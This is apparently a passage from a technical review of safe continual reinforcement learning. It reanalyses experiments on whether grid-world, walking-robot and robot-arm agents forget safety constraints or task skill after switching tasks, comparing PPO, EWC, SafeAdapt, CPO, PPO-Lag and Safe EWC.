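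In Frozen Lake, however, the rules guarantee part of this result. An agent that falls into a hole cannot reach the goal, and every agent began with perfect scores on both measures, so the share of reward lost could never be smaller than the share of safe episodes lost. Only the difference between the two losses is informative. It was 10 percentage points for plain PPO and 30 for EWC, and represents agents that forgot the way to the goal but did not fall. Poisoned Apple is better evidence that skill suffered more than safety, because an agent can eat a poisoned apple and carry on, but it has only one layout.

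The rate of safe choices also understates the loss, because even random moves are often safe. On a square with one hole beside it, three of the four moves are safe, so an agent moving at random would score about 0.75. A fall from 1.00 to 0.88 therefore erases about half of the improvement training had made over random moves.

### Larger lakes

Anisimov and colleagues repeated the experiment in three lakes of increasing size, each with holes arranged diagonally. The damage was much greater than in the standard lake, even when the diagonal lake was the same size.

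| Lake | Training on Task 2 | Safe choices in critical states | Fully safe episodes | Task 1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | PPO | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | PPO with EWC | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6×6 | PPO | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | PPO with EWC | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 8×8 | PPO | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | PPO with EWC | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
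| | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Every agent retrained with plain PPO fell into a hole. Their rates of safe choices were around 0.5. Moving at random would give the same rate if a typical critical square had two holes beside it, and a higher rate if it had one. The arrangement of the holes evidently mattered more than the size of the lake, since the rate hardly changed from 4×4 to 8×8 but differed greatly between the two 4×4 lakes.

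With EWC, agents in larger lakes chose safely in a larger share of critical states, but fewer of them completed a safe episode. Longer routes can explain this, because an agent has to choose safely on every critical square it crosses. If mistakes were independent, an agent that chose safely at a rate of 0.67 would get past three critical squares with probability 0.67³ = 0.30, and one with a rate of 0.79 would get past nine with probability 0.79⁹ = 0.12. These probabilities match the observed shares of safe episodes in the 4×4 and 8×8 lakes. The numbers of squares were chosen to fit, so the calculation shows only that routes of a plausible length would produce the pattern. Judging by the rate of safe choices alone would make EWC seem to work better in larger lakes, although more of its agents fell.

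The figures for the largest lake seem to come from eight runs, not the stated ten, since 0.12 and 0.88 are one eighth and seven eighths, rounded. With so few runs, the differences between 0.10 and 0.12 or between 0.80 and 0.88 are too small to be meaningful.

### A certified region as a control

A network might forget its first task because it is too small to retain both. SafeAdapt can test this because it trains the same network on the same second task while preventing it from becoming unsafe on the first.

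1. A program lists every critical state of Task 1 together with its safe actions.
2. For each of these states, the method adds up the probabilities of the safe actions. Let *M* be the largest number of safe actions in any critical state. If the total is above *M*/(1+*M*) in every critical state, the most probable action is always safe. With three safe actions, for example, the threshold is 3/4. If the three together have more than 3/4 of the probability, at least one of them has more than 1/4, while the unsafe action has less than 1/4.
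3. The method then looks for the largest box around the trained weights $\theta_{\text{source}}$ in which this condition always holds. Each weight $\theta_i$ may move by up to $\alpha_i$ in either direction. A technique called interval bound propagation passes these ranges through the network layer by layer and calculates the worst output that any combination of weights in the box could produce.
4. The agent trains on Task 2 with ordinary PPO, but after every update the method moves any weight that has left the box back to its edge:

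$$\theta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(\hat\theta,\ \theta_{\text{source}}-\alpha,\ \theta_{\text{source}}+\alpha\big).$$

Every policy inside the box is provably safe on Task 1, so the perfect safety scores in the tables follow from the proof and are not an experimental finding. The proof leaves open whether the box contains a policy that can solve Task 2, but all the SafeAdapt agents solved Task 2 in both 4×4 lakes. Nine out of ten also still reached the Task 1 goal in the standard lake, as did all ten in the diagonal lake.

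A network with two hidden layers of 64 units was therefore large enough to handle both maps. Plain PPO could have reached the same weights, but its objective did not favour them over weights that no longer worked on the first map. This supports Kirkpatrick and colleagues' argument that weights suited to a new task often exist close to those suited to an old one.

The argument is weaker in Poisoned Apple, where SafeAdapt agents stayed safe and solved Task 2, but their reward on Task 1 fell to 0.91, the same as with plain PPO. The network had enough capacity for the old safety and the new skill, but the experiment does not show that it had enough for the old skill as well. The result also shows that reward forgetting can occur without constraint forgetting, since SafeAdapt prevented all constraint forgetting but did not reduce reward forgetting.

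In the 8×8 lake, one in eight SafeAdapt agents failed to solve Task 2. The network may have been too small for the larger maps, or the box may have excluded some safe weights because interval bound propagation gives overcautious estimates. Anisimov and colleagues used the same network for every lake size, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

### How the agents became safe in the first place

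None of these agents trained under a cost limit. According to the appendix, the agents first learned to earn reward on Task 1 with PPO. The researchers then used supervised learning to train the network on the list of critical states and their safe actions until it chose a safe action in every listed state. In Frozen Lake, they also required the finished agent to reach the goal.

Unlike the agents in this experiment, a constrained agent would receive a cost only when it did something unsafe, so it might never learn the safe action on squares far from its usual route. Its rate of safe choices could therefore start well below 1.00, and it would have less off-route safety to lose. On the route itself, it would have had to learn the same moves as the agents tested here.

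Adding a cost limit to the second stage of training would probably not have prevented the Frozen Lake agents' failures on Task 1. The limit would have applied only to the holes in Task 2, and all the retrained agents already finished that task without falling. A limit might help more in environments like Poisoned Apple, where the network's input includes the hazards.

Other training choices may have affected how much safety the agents lost. PPO usually includes a small bonus for varied action choices, and in Frozen Lake this bonus was ten times larger during training on Task 2 than during the original training. A larger bonus makes the action probabilities more even, which could switch an agent from a safe action to an unsafe one when their probabilities were close. In Poisoned Apple the bonus stayed the same, and the agents lost less safety. Anisimov and colleagues also used only one EWC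 penalty strength, 5,000, in both worlds, and another value might have protected the agents better.

The results apply only to agents that always take their most probable action. SafeAdapt's certificate allows an unsafe action to keep a probability of almost 1/4 in a state with three safe actions, so an agent that sampled its actions could still fall. The method also needs a complete list of critical states, which is available for a small grid but not for a robot with continuous sensor readings. The agents switched tasks only once, so the experiment did not test how safety losses build up over a long sequence of tasks.

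### Re-tests outside grid worlds

A second study tested agents with learning switched off after further training, and these agents did train under a cost limit. In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) taught an industrial robot arm to reach four targets in simulation. If a joint reached its rotation limit, the episode ended and the agent incurred a cost. The arm then adapted to one target at a time, for only 100 episodes each, both in a more realistic simulation and on a real robot. After each target, the researchers tested the policy on all four, using five random seeds.

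When the agents adapted for reward alone, they learned to move faster, overshot the target and hit the joint limits. An EWC penalty did not prevent this. When the agents continued to train under a cost limit, their overall cost fell below that of the original policy, with or without EWC. Without EWC, their combined score for reward and cost was worse on the other targets than on the current one. With EWC the difference was slight. Since overall cost had fallen, the worse score on the other targets was probably mostly due to lower reward.

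The difference in hazards may explain the contrast with Frozen Lake. The joint limits were the same for every target, and the agents lowered their cost by moving more slowly, which is safer whatever the target, or by keeping their distance from targets near a limit. In Frozen Lake, a move that is safe on one map can lead into a hole on the other. But Josifovski and colleagues also tightened the cost limit to a tenth of its original value during adaptation, and this alone could have made the arm more cautious everywhere. They present the comparison in plots without exact figures, and the "other" targets include some to which the arm had not yet adapted.

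Other re-tests used agents without cost limits. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Nolle, Cusack and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car with PPO to park in four kinds of space in turn, and tracked its success in all four. Success in the earlier spaces dropped as soon as training moved on, and EWC only reduced the drop. An unsuccessful episode could end in a crash or run out of time, but the plots show only the success rate, so it is unclear from them whether the car became dangerous or merely unable to park. That distinction mattered for three of the seven failures with EWC in the standard Frozen Lake.

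*A Lifelong Learning Approach to Mobile Robot Navigation* (Liu, Xiao and Stone, 2020) presents a method for a physical robot that trains in several environments in turn and is then tested in all of them. The method stores a few examples from each earlier environment and alters any update whose gradient conflicts with the gradient computed on those examples. The same check could in principle protect a cost limit, but Liu and colleagues applied it to the robot's errors in copying good steering commands.

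*ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) re-tested self-driving planners that learn from recorded human driving. A planner passed a simulated scenario if it caused no collision, stayed on the road, drove in the right direction and made enough progress. One planner passed 48 of 56 scenarios before it trained on seven further groups of driving data. After training that adjusted only small added modules, it failed 28 of those 48 and passed two it had failed before. When the training also replayed stored examples from earlier groups, the planner failed only one of the 48.

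Without replay, the planner's overall driving score fell from 0.82 to 0.32 with the groups in one order, but only to 0.78 with the order reversed. The grid-world experiments tested each pair of layouts in only one order, so the losses might have been quite different if the agents had learned the second layout first.

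## Damaged walking robots under a fixed speed limit

The grid-world agents changed tasks only once, whereas Coursey and colleagues took constrained agents through seven task switches on two simulated walking robots by removing and restoring their legs. The agents kept learning throughout, so each return to an earlier body involved more training and did not separately test what they had retained. On the intact two-legged robot, the constrained agents' total cost was 4% to 8% of that of unconstrained PPO. But they also ran worse after each switch, and a robot that has forgotten how to run will stay under a speed limit even if it has forgotten the constraint too, so the low costs are weaker evidence of a remembered constraint than they seem.

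### The robots and their limits

HalfCheetah is a flat robot with one front leg and one back leg that runs along a line. Its policy receives 17 numbers, mostly joint angles and speeds, and sets six torques. At each step the robot earns its forward speed minus a small charge for effort:

$$r=v_x-0.1\,\lVert a\rVert^2 .$$

Ant has four legs and moves in a plane. Its policy receives 105 numbers and sets eight torques. The reward at each step is the robot's forward speed, plus 1 if it stays upright, minus penalties for effort and for hard contact with the ground.

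Each robot incurs a cost of 1 at every step in which it exceeds its speed limit, which is 3.21 metres per second for HalfCheetah and 2.62 for Ant. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* documentation, the designers set each limit at half the top speed a PPO agent reached after a million steps of training. An intact robot that learns to run well without regard to cost will therefore break the limit.

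The limit also caps reward. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a HalfCheetah that never speeds can earn at most 3,210, and an Ant about 3,620. An agent that averages more must be speeding.

*On-Policy Algorithms*, a benchmark published with the OmniSafe library of safe reinforcement learning code, shows how the algorithms behave when the robot's body never changes. After ten million training steps on the intact HalfCheetah, PPO had a cost of 919 per episode, so it was speeding on more than nine steps out of ten. With a cost limit of 25, CPO ended at 4.7, PPO-Lag at 3.4 and CPPO-PID at 8.1. On Ant, PPO ended at 958 and the three constrained methods between 12 and 15. All three can easily satisfy this constraint when they have a single task and plenty of training.

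Coursey and colleagues trained their agents in eight phases of a million steps each. The robot was intact in phases 1, 3, 6 and 8, had no back leg in phases 2 and 5, and had no front leg in phases 4 and 7. The Ant robot lost legs in pairs. The sensor readings for a missing leg disappeared and its torques had no effect, but the speed limit stayed the same. The damage had to be this severe because, with milder changes such as a different mass or friction, the agents could learn one policy that worked in every condition.

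### The 2025 comparison

In their 2025 study, Coursey and colleagues compared CPO, PPO with an EWC penalty (PPO+EWC), and their own algorithm, Safe EWC. PPO+EWC ignores cost. Safe EWC is PPO+EWC with 5 subtracted from the reward at every step on which the robot exceeds the speed limit. The table gives averages over five random seeds for HalfCheetah.

| Body | Measure | CPO | PPO+EWC | Safe EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
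| Intact | Total cost | 787 | 25,044 | 680 |
| | Reward forgotten | 46.6% | 26.1% | 19.6% |
| | Final reward | 2,034 | 4,690 | 2,693 |
| No back leg | Total cost | 386 | 1,074 | 396 |
| | Reward forgotten | 67.9% | 71.8% | 62.3% |
| | Final reward | 1,612 | 1,707 | 1,634 |
| No front leg | Total cost | 630 | 707 | 17 |
| | Reward forgotten | 108% | 30.8% | 36.2% |
| | Final reward | 1,123 | 1,386 | 1,144 |

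On the intact robot, CPO incurred about 3% of the cost of PPO+EWC but lost a much larger share of its reward to forgetting. Coursey and colleagues concluded that safe reinforcement learning algorithms cannot effectively avoid catastrophic forgetting, while continual learning algorithms such as PPO+EWC ignore safety. The second half of this conclusion is secure, because PPO+EWC's final reward of 4,690 is far above the ceiling of 3,210 and means the agent averaged at least 4.7 metres per second.

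Which algorithm forgot the most reward depended on the robot's body. The robot without its back leg lost slightly more reward under PPO+EWC than under CPO. On Ant, CPO forgot 15.1% of its reward on the intact body, 50.8% without the back legs and 44.4% without the front legs. The other two algorithms forgot less on all three Ant bodies, and on two of them they earned more reward when they returned to the body than when they had left it. They had learned more slowly and were still learning to walk when the legs changed.

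CPO's costs look low, but the totals do not show directly whether it met its limit of 25 per episode. According to *Safe Policy Optimization*, the documentation for the SafePO library that supplied CPO, the library collects 20,000 steps before each update by default, or fifty updates in a visit of a million steps. If the published totals add up one average episode cost per update, an agent that stayed exactly at its limit would total 1,250, and CPO was below this on every body. This interpretation is only a guess, since Coursey and colleagues describe the costs as recorded at each training step, but it would explain why the totals are so small.

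### Eight algorithms in 2026

The later study added plain PPO, PPO-Lag, CPPO-PID, experience replay and a variant called CF-EWC, which weakens EWC's protection of unsafe behaviour. Coursey and colleagues tuned the algorithms' settings separately for each robot and again used five seeds. The table shows averages across the three bodies, weighted equally. A normalised forgetting score of 0 means the agent kept all its reward between visits, and a score of 1 means it lost everything it had gained in training.

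| Algorithm | HalfCheetah: reward | Forgetting | Total cost | Ant: reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 2,676 | 0.001 | 1,010 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 2,689 | 0.013 | 801 |
| PPO+EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
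| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 | – | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 3,740 | 0.006 | 11,209 |

Experience replay has no result for Ant because it ran out of memory, and its low cost on HalfCheetah mostly reflects slow learning.

The four methods that limited or penalised cost during training (CPO, PPO-Lag, CPPO-PID and Safe EWC) had far lower totals than PPO, PPO+EWC and CF-EWC. The effect of constrained training persisted through seven switches, at least when results are averaged over whole visits, but these averages include up to a million steps of relearning after each switch.

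The second study repeats the first on HalfCheetah, but some results differ greatly. CPO's total cost on the robot without a front leg was 630 in 2025 and 39 in 2026. PPO+EWC's total cost on the intact robot fell from 25,044 to 17,594. Coursey and colleagues changed the algorithms' settings between the studies, and results from only five seeds can vary considerably by chance, so small differences between algorithms in either study are weak evidence.

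On Ant, the 2026 study evidently reports the same CPO runs as the 2025 study, so it does not replicate the CPO result. The CPO costs and final rewards match on all three bodies, down to the standard deviations. On the intact robot, for instance, both papers report a cost of 873.6 and a reward of about 2,901. The figures for PPO+EWC and Safe EWC differ, so those agents were new. The finding that CPO forgets more than other algorithms on Ant therefore rests on five training runs, not ten.

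### Do constrained agents forget more reward?

In 2026 Coursey and colleagues again concluded that safe methods tend to forget more, but their table supports this only for CPO. On HalfCheetah, CPPO-PID, PPO and PPO+EWC all had a forgetting score of 0.242, and PPO-Lag's was slightly higher. On Ant, CPPO-PID and PPO-Lag both scored close to zero, as did PPO.

The intact HalfCheetah gives a clearer comparison because all the agents visited it four times. The next table shows how much reward they lost between leaving that body and returning to it. Each percentage is the average loss divided by the average final reward.

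| Algorithm | Final reward | Reward lost on return | Share lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,892 | 591 | 15% | 20,007 |
| PPO+EWC | 3,599 | 694 | 19% | 17,594 |
| CPO | 2,076 | 813 | 39% | 832 |
| PPO-Lag | 2,328 | 284 | 12% | 1,611 |
| CPPO-PID | 2,311 | 273 | 12% | 1,075 |
| Safe EWC | 2,450 | 363 | 15% | 433 |

Adding a cost limit to PPO hardly changed the share of its reward that it lost. PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID lost a slightly smaller share than plain PPO, and less than half as much reward in absolute terms. These two comparisons are the most informative in the study because PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID are versions of PPO with a constraint added. On HalfCheetah, all three also used networks of the same size, with 32 units per layer. EWC, which is designed to prevent such losses, did not reduce them on HalfCheetah either.

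CPO differs from PPO in much more than its constraint. It builds on an older algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits each update by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and solves for the step directly. Its network on HalfCheetah had 128 units per layer, four times as many as PPO's. The limit on each policy change was 0.01 for CPO and 0.02 for the PPO methods. The published learning rate is 0.001 for CPO and 0.0003 for the others. The difference in learning rates may matter less than it seems, because CPO doesn't need a learning rate for its policy, and 0.001 is SafePO's default for the critic, the separate network that estimates future reward and cost.

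Network size alone is unlikely to explain CPO's forgetting. On Ant, CPO and PPO-Lag both had 64 units per layer and CPPO-PID had 128, yet only CPO forgot much. Coursey and colleagues suggest that TRPO learns faster than PPO on this robot. An agent close to its best can lose more performance when the task changes, while one still learning to walk may perform better when it returns to an earlier task. This explanation fits Ant, where most agents approached their best performance only near the end of the sequence. It fits HalfCheetah less well, since every algorithm except experience replay solved those tasks on the first visit.

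CPO's update rule may be partly responsible, because it relies on approximations that, according to Ji and colleagues, occasionally produce inappropriate policy updates. A sudden change to the robot's body could make such updates more likely, but Coursey and colleagues did not test this in either of their studies.

The tuning also favoured the methods designed to reduce forgetting. The researchers chose the settings of PPO+EWC by training it on the first two bodies and scoring it partly on its performance when it returned to the first. They chose the settings of the constrained methods by reward and cost on the first body alone, so those settings could have worked well on one task but made the methods forget quickly.

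Researchers would need to run unconstrained TRPO on the same sequence to find out whether CPO's constraint causes its forgetting. If TRPO also scored about 0.6 on HalfCheetah, the constraint would explain little of the forgetting. The comparison would be easy to make because OmniSafe already includes CPO, TRPO and two Lagrangian versions of TRPO.

### How lost skill hides a lost constraint

In the 2026 results, poor running alone kept cost low. PPO had no information about the speed limit, but HalfCheetah without its front leg mostly stayed within it. The damaged robot earned a reward of about 1,260 per episode, so its average forward speed was between 1.3 and 1.9 metres per second, depending on how much effort it used. That is below the limit of 3.21. PPO's total cost was 903 on this body, compared with 20,007 on the intact one.

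The speed limit therefore had little effect on training during the damaged phases of HalfCheetah, so training gave the agent little incentive to keep the restraint it had learned on the intact body. Any loss of restraint is also hardest to detect in these phases, because the robot cannot go fast enough to exceed the limit until its leg is restored.

Even on the intact robot, CPO has to learn to run again when it returns to the task. Its final reward there averaged 2,076 and the average loss on return was 813, so its reward averaged about 1,260 in the first 20 episodes back. This implies an average speed of about 40% to 60% of the limit, depending on effort. For the robot without its back leg, the same subtraction gives a reward of about −420. The penalty for effort can reach 0.6 per step, or 600 per episode, so a robot could get −420 by thrashing its remaining leg without moving forward.

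A low average speed doesn't rule out violations, though. If a robot earned 1,260 by running just above the limit for 390 steps and standing still for the rest, its cost would be 390, more than fifteen times the allowed amount. The back-leg results suggest that some damaged robots moved in bursts. CPO's total cost on that body was 615, about half of PPO's 1,196, although CPO's final reward corresponds to an average speed of only 1.7 to 2.3 metres per second.

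Lost skill can also hide the difference between a constrained algorithm and an unconstrained one. In the 2025 study, CPO and PPO+EWC had similar total costs on the robot without a front leg, at 630 and 707 respectively. Results from this robot alone would suggest that constrained training achieved almost nothing. In 2026, the same comparison gave 39 for CPO and 656 for PPO+EWC.

A damaged Ant could still exceed the speed limit, so training under a cost limit continued to penalise speeding throughout the sequence. PPO's total cost was 14,360 on the intact robot, 7,807 without the front legs and 5,376 without the back legs. CPO's total was between 872 and 914 on all three bodies, and PPO-Lag's ranged from 938 to 1,072.

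But on this robot, most agents were still getting faster over the eight phases, so cost could rise between visits because the robot had learned to run rather than because the agent had forgotten the limit. With PPO+EWC, for example, reward was about 330 higher when training returned to the intact Ant than when it had left.

Researchers could reduce both problems by comparing cost at equal reward. They could find the point in each visit at which the agent first recovers, say, 90% of its earlier reward, and compare its cost there with its cost at the same reward on the previous visit. The cost would be higher if the robot had relearned to walk but not to obey the limit. A constraint that doesn't depend on speed, such as a limit on torso tilt, would be even better, since a clumsy robot would probably violate it more often.

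### Violations just after a switch

In the training curves for cost, Coursey and colleagues saw violations increase at the start of a task under every method, although the speed limit never changed. They report that Safe EWC kept its cost lower than CPO's at these moments, before CPO returned to safe behaviour. They do not quantify the increase for the walking robots.

The totals limit how long any severe forgetting could have lasted. CPO's total cost on the intact HalfCheetah was 832 per visit, 4.2% of PPO's. PPO accumulates that much in about 42,000 steps, or 42 episodes. If all of CPO's violations came straight after a switch, it could have accumulated cost at PPO's rate for the first 42 episodes of each visit and stayed within the limit for the remaining 958. The total cost is equally compatible with severe but brief constraint forgetting and with none.

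Not all of the increases can be forgetting, because two of the seven switches introduced a body that the agent had never controlled. A gait learned on two legs may make a one-legged robot lurch forward, but the agent had not yet learned to limit that body's speed. Only the five returns to a familiar body can reveal constraint forgetting, and on HalfCheetah, speeding is easy only after the three returns to the intact body.

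The way PPO-Lag adjusts its penalty weight λ would also make it more likely to speed at those three points. Cost was mostly below the limit on the damaged HalfCheetah, so λ would have been falling. At the adjustment rate of 0.034 that Coursey and colleagues used, λ would drop by 0.85 at every update with zero cost and soon reach zero. Once the leg worked again, the agent could speed without penalty until λ rose again.

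The costs fit this account. On the intact HalfCheetah, PPO-Lag's total cost was 1,611, nearly twice CPO's 832. CPPO-PID, which reacts faster to violations, was in between at 1,075. On the intact Ant, where damage did not remove the hazard and λ was less likely to fall, PPO-Lag's total was only 17% above CPO's. In the OmniSafe benchmark, where the robot's body never changed, PPO-Lag ended with a lower cost on HalfCheetah than CPO or CPPO-PID. Some of PPO-Lag's excess cost could still come from its initial learning.

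If this explanation is right, much of PPO-Lag's excess comes from drift in a single number, λ, rather than from forgetting in the network. An operator could easily fix this by storing λ at the end of each task and restoring it when the same body returns, since these experiments assume that the timing of each switch is known. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) takes a broader approach by adjusting the constraints themselves as the environment changes, which reduced violations more than fixed constraints did.

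### Protecting weights with and without a cost signal

Safe EWC replaces the reward with

$$r_{\text{Safe EWC}}=r-5c,$$

where *c* is the cost at that step. Coursey and colleagues chose the 5 by dividing the highest reward that PPO+EWC achieved by its highest cost, so that the two would carry equal weight. A short calculation shows why it works so well here. A HalfCheetah running at the limit earns 3.21 per step before the charge for effort. To earn more than this while paying the penalty of 5, it would have to exceed 8.21 metres per second. Even after ten million steps, OmniSafe's PPO agent averaged only about 7. At any speed these robots actually reached, speeding was a losing strategy.

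Ray and colleagues had argued against this kind of fixed penalty. Here, though, the reward and the cost both depend on speed, so a suitable value is easy to find and works on every robot body. The fixed penalty also still applies during the damaged phases, when PPO-Lag's penalty weakens.

Safe EWC had the lowest total cost on both robots. On Ant its total was 312, against 801 for the next best method. On HalfCheetah it was 393, against 496 for CPO, a difference well within the variation between runs. These lower totals don't prove that Safe EWC remembered the constraint better, because it was also trained to a stricter standard. Its penalty applies from the first violation, while CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID can incur a cost of 25 per episode with no pressure to reduce it.

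In the 2025 experiment, Safe EWC started with a higher cost than CPO on the intact HalfCheetah but had a lower cost by the fourth visit. Coursey and colleagues suggest that Safe EWC may have remembered the constraint between visits. It may also have kept reducing its violations towards zero while CPO settled near its cost limit.

CF-EWC, short for Cost-Fisher EWC, keeps the ordinary reward and uses cost only to decide which weights to protect. After each task, EWC estimates how important each weight was from a sample of *N* steps. CF-EWC gives unsafe steps less influence on that estimate:

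$$F_i\approx\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{1+c_n}\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\log\pi(a_n\mid s_n)\right)^2 .$$

The method was meant to let the agent overwrite the weights responsible for its violations while preserving those responsible for its safe behaviour. Its total cost on HalfCheetah was 6,294, barely below PPO+EWC's 6,423, and on Ant it was slightly higher than PPO+EWC's.

The formula may explain this. In these tasks $c_n$ is either 0 or 1, so an unsafe step counts half as much as a safe one. If an agent speeds on 90% of its steps, and the gradients are of similar size throughout, the estimate for every weight falls to about 55% of its usual value. The agent would behave much like one trained with ordinary EWC and a penalty about half as strong. In their 2025 tuning runs, Coursey and colleagues tried penalty strengths from 0.5 to 100 and found that a stronger penalty did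 not reliably make the agent remember more, so halving it should change little.

A more precise formula would not have solved the underlying problem, because the agent had never learned to stay under the speed limit. It exceeded the limit even on an intact robot, and EWC preserved that behavior. On Ant, EWC increased the violations along with the reward, raising PPO's total cost from 9,181 to 11,062 and its average reward from 3,282 to 3,645.

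Coursey and colleagues also tested a version of Safe EWC that adds 5 times the cost to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, instead of subtracting it from the reward. On HalfCheetah, the total cost rose from 393 to 6,423. They suggest that the cost term may have been too weak compared with the reward and EWC terms.

But the results are exactly those of PPO+EWC, which has no cost penalty at all. The average reward, the forgetting score, the total cost and the published standard deviations all agree to the last digit. A weak penalty would have changed at least some of these figures. The likelier explanation is that the penalty had no effect whatever. Once the agent has collected a batch of experience, the cost in that batch is a fixed number, $\bar c$. Changing the network's weights cannot alter it, so

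$$\nabla_\theta\big(\mathcal L(\theta)+5\,\bar c\big)=\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal L(\theta).$$

The loss is larger, but training moves the weights in the same direction as before. By contrast, subtracting a cost from the reward lowers the advantage of the action that caused it, so PPO makes that action less probable. The matching figures could also be a copying error in the table. Either way, the test doesn't show that a cost term in the loss is ineffective in general. PPO-Lag in effect uses one, but it multiplies the cost advantage by each action's probability ratio, so the term depends on the network's weights.

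The experiments also leave open whether EWC contributed anything to the safety of Safe EWC. Coursey and colleagues tested PPO, PPO+EWC, and PPO+EWC with the cost penalty, but they did not test PPO with the penalty and no EWC. Adding EWC alone lowered the total cost on HalfCheetah by 13% and raised it on Ant by 20%. Adding the penalty to PPO+EWC then lowered the cost by 94% on HalfCheetah and 97% on Ant, so the penalty may account for nearly all of the reduction. To test whether protecting weights can preserve a constraint, an experiment would have to start with an agent that already satisfies it, then train that agent further with and without EWC, using no cost signal in either case.

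## A robot arm with the same hazard in every task

With the walking robots, a loss of skill could hide the loss of a constraint. A robot arm working beside a mug of coffee should be a better test, because an arm that has lost skill can still knock the mug over. Coursey and colleagues (2026) used such an arm and kept the mug in every task. With CPO, violations rose sharply when training moved from closing a faucet to pushing a button, and again when the button task returned. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgot the constraint. The second rise gives this some support, but both rises have other possible explanations, and a single training run accounted for most of CPO's constraint cost on the button task.

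### Three tasks beside a mug

Safe Continual World adds a hazard to the robot-arm benchmark that Wołczyk and colleagues built. The arm learns to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, then repeats the sequence. It trains for 2 million steps on each task before switching, so a full run has 12 million steps and five task switches. Coursey and colleagues first tried the benchmark's original ten tasks, but algorithms like PPO could not reliably learn most of them in the time available, even without a hazard. They then picked these three easier tasks, which all involve reaching forward and pushing something, so that agents could carry skills from one task to the next.

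The mug stands between the arm and its goal, and its position varies from episode to episode. The policy receives the positions of the mug, the gripper, the objects and the goal, as well as the mug's orientation, but no task label. Wołczyk and colleagues had given each task its own output layer, which protects part of the network from later training, but Coursey and colleagues do not mention doing so.

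The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, from 0 when it is upright to 90 when it lies flat. This rule is the same in every task, so a rise in cost after a task switch cannot come from a new definition of safety. An episode lasts 500 steps and continues after the mug falls. The arm could in theory set the mug upright again, but if it doesn't, an earlier fall adds more cost. A mug knocked flat at step 50 adds about 40,500 to the episode's cost, and one knocked flat at step 450 adds about 4,500, so a higher cost doesn't always mean more accidents.

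### Success and cost on each task

The table gives averages over five random seeds. "Success lost" is the success rate at the end of the first visit to a task minus the rate at the start of the second. Total cost is in thousands, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Task | Measure | PPO | CPO | PPO-Lag | CPPO-PID | PPO+EWC | Safe EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faucet | Success | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
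| | Success lost | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.70 | −0.01 |
| | Total cost | 290 ± 362 | 106 ± 39 | 31 ± 12 | 24 ± 19 | 237 ± 265 | 17 ± 4 |
| Button | Success | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| | Success lost | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| | Total cost | 4 ± 7 | 8 ± 15 | 122 ± 147 | 5 ± 6 | 40 ± 78 | 42 ± 31 |
| Drawer | Success | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
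| | Success lost | 0.40 | 0.81 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.25 | −0.03 |
| | Total cost | 43 ± 41 | 92 ± 135 | 15 ± 9 | 26 ± 25 | 114 ± 182 | 16 ± 14 |

CPO lost twice as much success as PPO on the drawer, but half as much on the faucet. Both gaps are only a little over two standard errors. Since they point in opposite directions, they don't show that constrained training made the arm forget its skills faster. PPO-Lag, CPPO-PID and Safe EWC lost almost nothing, but they had learned very little to begin with.

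The costs are even less certain. The study reports 21 total costs for the arm, including those for CF-EWC, whose results resembled those of PPO and PPO+EWC. In 12 of the 21, the standard deviation is larger than the mean. CPO's average cost across the three tasks was 39% below PPO's, but the whole difference came from the faucet. On the button and the drawer, CPO's average cost was about twice PPO's. On the intact two-legged robot, by contrast, CPO's total cost was 96% below PPO's. The arm results therefore give little sign that CPO ever learned to protect the mug much better than PPO, which ignores cost.

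On the button task, being good at the task seems to have kept agents from hitting the mug. PPO had no incentive to avoid the mug, yet it succeeded at every attempt and had the lowest cost of any algorithm. PPO-Lag succeeded 28% of the time and had the highest cost. A well-practised push may miss the mug, while a half-learned one hits it. PPO+EWC appears to be an exception, with perfect success and a cost of 40,000, but its standard deviation is so large that one run must have caused at least about 90% of that cost.

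On the faucet and drawer tasks, the agents that rarely succeeded had the lowest costs, probably because they seldom reached far enough to touch the mug. So the arm only partly removes the problem with the walking robots. An agent that has forgotten its task may spill more coffee if it still reaches forward, or none if it has stopped reaching.

### Two onset spikes

Coursey and colleagues plot CPO's cost around both switches from the faucet to the button, and it jumped after each one. They do not report how high the spikes were or how long they lasted, and they do not discuss the switches into the other two tasks in the same detail. They add that the other constrained methods, which succeeded less often, did not lose their safety as drastically as CPO.

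CPO's total cost was 8,388 per visit on the button, against 106,108 on the faucet. At its average faucet rate, CPO would have accumulated the button total in about 160,000 steps, or 8% of a visit, so the arm could have been that unsafe after each switch to the button for roughly that long at most. The spikes that Coursey and colleagues single out also occurred on the task where CPO was safest overall.

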